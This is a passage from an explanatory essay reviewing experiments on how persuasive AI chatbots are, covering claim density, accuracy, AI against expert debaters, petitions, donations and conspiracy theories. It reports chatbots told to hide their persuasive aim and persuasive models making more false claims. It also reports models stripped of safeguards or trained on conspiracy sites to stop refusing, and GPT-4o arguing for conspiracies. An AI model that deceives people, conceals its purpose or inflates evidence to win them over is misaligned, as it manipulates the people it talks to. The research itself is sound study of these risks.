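Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to a chatbot. A message by GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model raised it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories that conversation is an especially persuasive format. But part of the gap may come from the amount of text, because a nine-minute conversation contains much more material than a 200-word message, which takes about a minute to read.

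The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o about one of ten selected issues, the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of the original. In a second round of conversations on a much wider range of issues, 42% of the effect remained. The static message's effect had fallen less, from 6.1 points to 3.0, and was now almost equal to the conversation's. Both later estimates are rough, but the gap between the two effects had narrowed by more than chance would usually explain.

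Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that opinions last longer when people have thought about the arguments. Some of the change in opinion did last, but the part that faded seems to have been the extra persuasion from conversation.

### Larger models and better-trained ones

Researchers often measure a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Across the 17 models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested without training them in persuasion, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. In the first experiment, the smallest model moved participants by 1.2 points, and a version of Meta's Llama trained with about 5,000 times as much computation moved them by 8.7.

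The link between size and persuasiveness was clearest among openly available models that the researchers had post-trained identically. There was no reliable link among models that companies had post-trained with their own undisclosed methods. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved participants by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version by 11.8. Outsiders think the two are the same size, so the difference presumably comes from what OpenAI changed in post-training. The difference was 3.5 points in a direct comparison across all conditions, slightly more than the gain the trend predicts from using a hundred times the computation of the largest models then available.

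Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used supervised fine-tuning, which meant training a model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment so that it would imitate them. This added 0.3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Their other method used a reward model, a separate system that scores possible replies. To build it, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would move, given the exchange so far. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

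Some statistics show what this kind of selection can achieve. Suppose that the replies a model might write at a given moment vary in persuasiveness along a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with the replies' real persuasiveness. The expected advantage over a reply picked at random is then about:

1.63*ρσ* for the best-scoring of 12 replies, and 1.87*ρσ* for the best-scoring of 20

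Adding candidates therefore brings diminishing returns, and the method does little for a model whose replies are all similar. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is one reason the method added 2.3 points to the Llama models but only about 0.6 to the commercial ones.

The small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, a gain of 51% that put it roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems. This is plausible, but the small model's gain depended on a reward model that selected its replies, and that reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o.

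A later study ranks the training methods differently. For *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. They started by training a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Fine-tuning it further on persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage of preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments, made no detectable difference.

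The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dalmiere and colleagues drew their pairs of arguments from the same collection they had used for fine-tuning, so the last stage may have added little new information. Hackenburg's reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations and filtered out weak replies during each conversation. A model trained only on conspiracy websites is also easier to improve on than one trained for ordinary conversation. Dalmiere's newer study is much smaller and was not preregistered. Its GPT-4 texts shifted readers' views no more than neutral texts did, which is hard to reconcile with the six-point effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured for a single short message. Still, the study suggests that the value of a training method depends heavily on the data and the starting model.

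### Facts did better than stories

In each conversation, the chatbot received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The simplest was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each specified a strategy. The information strategy was to present plenty of facts and evidence, the debate strategy was to use rhetorical techniques drawn from the UK Parliament, and the norms strategy was to show that other people agreed with the stance. Storytelling meant building a narrative, and moral reframing meant appealing to values the listener already held. In deep canvassing, which human campaigners have used to reduce prejudice, the chatbot drew out the participant's views at length before arguing. The eighth prompt described all six strategies and let the model choose among them.

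The table gives each prompt's effect relative to the plain one, in percentage points, and the average number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation.

| Prompt | Effect, all experiments | Effect, last experiment | Claims, last experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategy | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
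| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Plain instruction | – | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved participants by 10.6 points relative to the control group, and the plain prompt to persuade moved them by 8.3. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt. Giving the model details about the participant added less than half a point on average.

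These results don't show that stories and careful listening are poor ways to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these methods may work less well when a machine uses them, for instance if people find its empathy hollow. A chatbot that spends much of a nine-minute conversation asking questions also has less time to argue. Still, the ranking should surprise anyone who expected AI persuasion to depend on psychological technique. The most effective prompt produced conversations that superficially resemble the rational persuasion many ethicists consider innocent.

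### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 across prompts. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Across all combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the models that companies had post-trained.

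Those percentages describe differences between the averages of experimental conditions, so they don't explain why one participant's opinion changed a lot and another's, in the same condition, didn't change at all. The correlation of 0.77 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, we can be confident that the choice of prompt caused differences in persuasion. But besides adding factual claims, a prompt that asks for facts may make the chatbot more specific, more confident in tone, more expert-sounding, or less likely to include pleasantries. We can credit the claims with the whole effect only if we assume that the prompt influenced opinions solely by changing how many claims the chatbot made.

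Two results cast some doubt on that. In the last experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain prompt but was slightly less persuasive, perhaps because a policy's popularity is weak evidence that it would work. The reward model added about 1.2 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.3 points per claim would explain roughly 0.35 points of a 2.3-point gain. Most of its benefit must have come from something else, such as choosing claims that mattered more to the reader.

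A clean test would vary only the number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer by limiting an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, which removed its advantage over coached debaters. But these limits changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims.

Even if the claims caused the persuasion, they could have done so in two ways. Participants may have weighed them as evidence, or they may have taken a long list as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students apparently did. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned followed the same pattern as the claim counts, but this doesn't show which happened, because a person can feel well informed either way.

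### More claims, and more false ones

Weighing claims as evidence helps only if the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the human fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The models were less accurate in the conditions where they were most persuasive. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model made the Llama models slightly less accurate, and the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the earlier version.

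Participants also received more true claims under the information prompt, which the percentages don't show. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. If we round these figures to 25 and 10, a participant received about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims under the information prompt, compared with about 8 and 2 under another prompt. That is roughly twice as many accurate claims and four or five times as many inaccurate ones.

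If Ruth had talked to this chatbot and checked two of its claims at random, she would have had about a 62% chance of finding at least one inaccurate claim. But most participants in a short paid conversation had no particular reason to look anything up.

The loss of accuracy could be a cause of the greater persuasiveness, since a chatbot that can make things up can always produce the ideal statistic. Or it could be a by-product, if a model that has to produce 25 claims runs out of accurate ones. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

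This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the instruction hardly changed what the model did. Conversations under the information prompt in that experiment averaged about nine claims, so an extra 2.5% of claims being false means about one more false claim in every four conversations. At that rate, even a very persuasive false claim could not change the average effect much.

Two other results, however, support the by-product explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Supervised fine-tuning also made the Llama models about five percentage points more accurate without noticeably changing how persuasive they were. Overall, the evidence favours this explanation, but not decisively. If it is right, falsehood does not make these chatbots persuasive, and a developer might be able to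 remove many of the errors without making the chatbots much less persuasive. Even then, the errors may not be harmless, since a participant persuaded by 25 claims, ten of them wrong, has failed to check something that mattered.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect, which averaged 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among participants who had initially disagreed with the stance. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study.

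### Elections, and a newer model

In the same month, *Nature* published a companion study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. They had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Voters' preferences shifted more than they typically do after video advertisements. The chatbots again relied mainly on facts and evidence. In all three countries, those arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

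This seems to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign contact has no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections, but the field experiments they reviewed dealt with real campaigns, where people can shut the door or throw away the leaflet. Lin's participants, like Hackenburg's, had signed up for a study and then talked to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because it is unclear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a machine that is trying to change their mind.

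*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used the information prompt with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with it about one of 60 issues from the earlier study. Among the third who saw no label or warning, agreement rose by 12.6 points. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2025 figures. The study used issues on which people had proved persuadable, and it measured change from before to after, with no control group that skipped the persuasion. The result does show that the approach still works with a more recent model.

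The experiment mainly tested whether a warning would make people harder to persuade. A third of the participants saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and their agreement rose by 13.1 points, about as much as without the label. This is not very surprising, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Another third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to keep its purpose hidden. Their agreement rose by only 6.3 points. They also reported arguing back more in their own minds, and they didn't cut the conversation short.

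The claims available to the chatbot were the same in each group, so the disclosure seems to have prompted people to check the source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had already told everyone that the chatbot was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, but this apparently had less effect than seeing what the campaign had told the chatbot to do. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning that the chatbot would argue for one side from that of learning that it had been told to hide this. Some participants may have been reacting to the concealment rather than judging the evidence better, although those who learned of the instructions did not report significantly more anger than those who saw only the label.

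## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The experiments described so far compared chatbots with one another or with a page of text, so they don't show whether a chatbot persuades better than a capable person. If Ruth's chatbot were no more persuasive than a well-briefed campaigner on her doorstep, it would raise mostly the worries that human persuaders already raise.

Research up to 2025 did not clearly show whether LLMs are more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier comparisons and found no consistent difference, although results varied widely between studies. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues point out that the human persuaders in such studies often had little reason to try hard.

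Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited skilled, well-paid persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first circulated as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control conversation with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders ran on several leading models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and used the fact-heavy approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

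### The human side

The first group of persuaders consisted of 132 crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. To find more talented amateurs, the researchers had already run a three-week knockout tournament among 1,154 crowd workers. They invited back roughly the top tenth, and 87 took part.

The researchers also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues that every group argued about and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. Finally, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations.

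The table gives each group's effect relative to the control conversation, and the AI's lead over that group, in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours' paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
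| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours' paid preparation in all, about 25 conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill and preparation evidently helped, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the crowd workers did. But the AI was more persuasive than every human group, and moved people about 50% further than the debaters did. In the first two experiments, the highest estimated effect for any one human persuader was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged about 14.

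The coaching gave 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with the system that had beaten them. They could argue with it and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, so they had apparently noticed what the AI did differently. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers compared the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. (The 4.6 in the table comes from a model that pools the experiments.)

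### Holding the AI to human speed

Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much of the AI's lead depended on this length and speed by adding a restricted AI that had to send replies about as long as a debater's, after a similar wait.

The delay was easy to impose, but the length was harder, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day. Call the debaters' average length *E*, the AI's average so far *M*, and the share of planned conversations already collected *p*. The next target was then:

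(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose *E* is 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations. The new target is (54 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 50 words. Meeting it would bring the final average back to 54. In the experiment, the restricted AI averaged 55 words per reply, with a delay of 92 seconds.

The restricted AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6, while the unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one. The restricted AI still matched people with years of competitive experience and days of preparation, but the AI's advantage over them depended on being able to write more and faster than a person can.

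The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the AI more humanlike.

Some arithmetic illustrates how differently the two versions burdened the reader. Conversations ran to about 6.5 replies with or without the limits. Assume that a participant reads 238 words a minute:

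- Unrestricted: 6.5 × 294 ≈ 1,900 words, or eight minutes' reading.
- Restricted: 6.5 × 55 ≈ 360 words, or a minute and a half.

In a fourteen-minute conversation, someone who read everything the unrestricted AI wrote would have about six minutes left for thinking and typing. The restricted AI's pauses added up to about ten minutes, during which its partner could think of objections or about something unrelated. Neither conversation left enough time to look up the claims. At five minutes per claim, the rate assumed for Ruth earlier, she would need about three hours to check 37 claims and an hour to check 12.

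The limits therefore changed several things at once. The AI may have lost its lead because it made fewer claims, because people had more time to think of counterarguments, or because they got bored waiting a minute and a half for each reply. Testing one AI that sent short messages instantly and another that sent long messages slowly would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment included neither.

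Hackenburg and colleagues have other evidence for their preferred explanation, the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims was also more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

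The coached debaters fit this account less well. The researchers report that the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 in messages of nearly the same length and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have made up the difference in another way, perhaps by choosing more important claims or by responding more closely to what the other person had just written. So the number of claims may explain much of why unrestricted AI wins without being the only thing that persuades.

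### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging how strong the case is.

The reasons differ in what they imply about critical evaluation. A participant who gives each claim its proper weight is doing what a careful person should, provided the claims are true and reasonably representative. A participant who treats the number of claims as a cue has skipped checking whether they support the conclusion. In the intermediate case, someone might examine the one convincing argument carefully and still be misled, because the AI had in effect tried dozens of arguments on them and only one needed to work.

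The shape of the results might seem to help. Going from 12 claims to 37 tripled the number but raised the persuasive effect by less than half, from a little under 10 points to about 14. If every claim added the same amount, we would expect a much bigger increase. The second explanation predicts diminishing returns. If each claim independently has, say, a 5% chance of being the one that convinces a given reader, the chance that at least one of *n* claims does so is:

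1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37, so tripling the list less than doubles the chance.

But the other two explanations can produce the same kind of curve. Later claims may add less weight because they overlap with earlier ones, and a reader impressed by a list of 12 claims may be only slightly more impressed by a list of 37. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to vary the quality of the claims as well as their number. If adding weak claims persuaded people as much as adding good ones, that would suggest that readers were using the number of claims as a cue.

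### Errors that nobody noticed

Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The question is an imperfect test, because a participant could think a partner was mistaken but not dishonest. But Hackenburg and colleagues found elsewhere, too, that people failed to notice inaccuracy. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with people being persuaded. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, as we would expect if inaccurate claims also contributed.

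Participants had a few minutes and often little knowledge of the subject, and a false figure for the number of children in poverty looks much like a true one, so it would be harsh to call them careless. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at about 7 points compared with about 5 among those who knew more. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The researchers conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience.

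### Confidence as a rival explanation

Liu and colleagues (often cited as Schoenegger et al., after the first author of an earlier version) attribute part of AI's advantage to its confident manner. They had people take a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, while exchanging messages with a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned it for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice might be unhelpful.

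Quiz takers chose the answer that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for on 67.5% of questions, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider when the persuaders argued for the wrong answer, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for correct answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones.

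The researchers then looked for features of Claude's writing that might explain the gap. They counted maximizers, words such as "completely" and "totally" that express the highest degree of something. They attributed about 1.5 points of the gap to maximizers by multiplying the difference in how often Claude and the humans used them by the strength of their association with compliance. When the researchers considered several features together, only maximizers made a statistically significant contribution, and word count was no longer significant.

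The estimates don't show that confidence mattered more than length. In the combined analysis, word count contributed an estimated 4.8 points, more than three times as much as maximizers, but that estimate was much less certain, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, but the study was too imprecise to show how much this difference mattered. A second model, DeepSeek v3, used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues treat these analyses as exploratory and note that confident words may accompany other features they didn't measure.

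Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea on their own conversations and found no support for it. Their AI persuaders used fewer maximizers than the humans did, and adjusting for these words did not reduce the AI's lead. Both results could be right. A quiz question leaves little room for argument, so a partner's certainty may be the best available sign of whether they know the answer. Sounding certain probably adds less in a policy conversation, where there are reasons to discuss.

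The quiz also shows that people can notice when a persuader is unreliable. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Among quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate of following its advice fell from 72.6% before to 60.5% afterward. After the same experience with a human persuader, compliance barely changed. People who know one of the answers can use it to judge their source on the rest, but this is hard to do in a policy conversation where they know none of the figures.

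### Ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's effect was still distinguishable from zero.

The researchers conclude that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to come only from people saying what they think the experimenter wants to hear. They also conclude that if the AI had worked by giving people no time to think, its effects should have faded faster than the humans', because poorly examined opinions don't last, according to Petty and Cacioppo's model. Instead, the AI kept about 14% of its effect, compared with about 5% for the humans.

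This second argument is rather weak. The interval for the humans' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they could have kept anywhere from none to about a quarter of their initial effect. The AI could have kept between roughly 3% and a quarter. Because so little of either effect remained, the experiment was unlikely to detect a moderate difference in how fast they faded. The comparison also assumes that people examined the humans' arguments properly, and the researchers did not ask any group to think carefully.

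About 85% of the AI's effect disappeared, which is at least as relevant. The model would predict this for opinions people had not thought through, although many opinions fade if nothing reinforces them. Most of the loss may happen early. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that only about a third of the effect remained after one month in the American election experiment. That study used different issues and AI models, so the comparison is only rough.

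### Getting people to act

An opinion that fades within ten months may still matter if the person acts on it first, for example by donating money the same afternoon.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that used real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a website and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. After talking for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to hide its persuasive aim, participants were more likely to sign than a control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

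The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight approaches, giving facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and an AI that could combine all the approaches increased it by 23.7. In the first experiment, facts about the issue increased signing about as much as other prompts did, so only the second experiment provides evidence that facts are less effective at getting people to act.

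Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how far an approach changed opinions and how far it changed behaviour. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight of the second. With so few conditions, both estimates are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the second is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The ranking of the approaches is better evidence that effects on opinions and behaviour differ, though the facts-only approach still persuaded many people to sign.

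The petition experiments also suggest why a chatbot might affect opinions and signing differently. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. If Ruth already favoured closing the main street, a chatbot could get her signature just by asking whether she had a minute now, without changing any of her beliefs. She would then have less to evaluate, and there would be less reason to say that the chatbot bypassed her judgement about the closure. She might still object that it hid what it was trying to get her to do.

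In their fourth experiment comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested fundraising. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Because information about issues had worked relatively poorly with petitions, the researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

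Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI persuaded a few more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The ratio of roughly three to one is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI clearly had the larger effect. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversation nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on what they gave.

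This experiment had no restricted AI, so it doesn't show whether throughput explains the AI's lead. The canvassers had also presumably learned their trade by talking to people, so a typed task was much closer to the AI's usual work than to theirs.

### Who would have the conversation?

The format may have favoured the AI in other ways. The software stopped everyone from pasting text, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues needed these rules to keep people from sending AI-written answers, but a real campaign worker could reply faster by pasting in a prepared paragraph. Experienced salespeople or politicians might also do better than debaters.

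The persuaders and participants were also strangers to each other. A friend who has lived in Ruth's town for twenty years may persuade her with one sentence about the last time the council closed a road, because she has some idea how far to trust them. The experiments don't show how an AI's persuasiveness would compare with that of a friend, or of someone in the same room.

All the study participants had also agreed to have the conversation in exchange for payment. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that holding someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would save a campaign between a quarter and a half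 of its cost per persuaded voter, much less than the AI's speed of 294 words in under a second might suggest.

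## Chatbots that argue for and against conspiracy theories

Most of the policy questions in the earlier experiments have no agreed answer, so a ten-point shift in opinion doesn't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. Conspiracy theories make a better test, because most of the popular ones are false. If critical evaluation works in conversations with a chatbot, people should be easier to talk out of a false theory than into one.

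### Talking believers out of a theory

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful plotters. Psychologists have often attributed belief in such theories to needs such as the wish for control or certainty, and concluded that evidence will do little to change it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and two people may hold the same theory for different reasons. An LLM, unlike a leaflet, can respond to whatever a particular person brings up.

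In two studies, American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which was given their reasons and instructed to argue them out of the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. After an average of 8.4 minutes, belief had fallen by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than in the control group in one study, and by 12.3 points more in the other, a drop of about 20% from believers' starting level. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

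The change also lasted. In the first study, belief was no higher ten days or two months later than just after the conversation. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, political opinions moved most of the way back within months. Perhaps this is because voters keep hearing both sides of a policy, while people who have given up a conspiracy theory about the moon landings seldom hear new arguments for it.

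In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the published data, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 they released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 reported in the article. They still find a fall of about 20% that lasts two months, though the point estimates above come from the original version. Independent replication is more reassuring than any reanalysis of the same data, and according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

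### Did the evidence do the work?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand think they persuaded people by giving them reasons. In an essay that appeared in Slovenian as *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, they describe many believers as fairly rational but misinformed. People who doubt the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 often point out, correctly, that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees, then adds context they lacked. It cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, according to which the fuel burns hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half. That loss of strength is enough to bring down a tower.

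*Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up by the same three researchers, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants. The effect survived when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, asked them to debate it, or had the AI offer information without otherwise trying to persuade. It vanished only when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence, so a friendly manner or a machine's apparent authority was evidently not enough.

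Other studies support this. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that debunking also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI, rather than because of it. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that chatbots reduced belief even in antisemitic theories, which have deep ties to religious and ethnic identity.

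Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims as true and the rest as misleading. But this doesn't show that participants could tell the claims were true. Hardly anyone can have looked up the strength of hot steel during an eight-minute conversation, and invented evidence might have worked just as well. The Conversation's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theory rabbit holes?* raised this worry at the time, asking what it means for true beliefs if chatbots are good at dislodging false ones.

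### The same method in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those whose belief lay between 25 and 75. They needed people who could move in either direction, because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. They randomly assigned an LLM to argue either against the theory or for it, which they call "bunking". An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

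In Study 1, 1,092 people discussed a conspiracy theory with a version of GPT-4o that had lost virtually all its safeguards through further training and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of promoting the theory, so if debunking had an average advantage in this study, it was very small.

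Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered the public. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model was told to argue for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.9 points when it was told to argue against it. The sizes of the two effects again did not differ significantly. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this, as the model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

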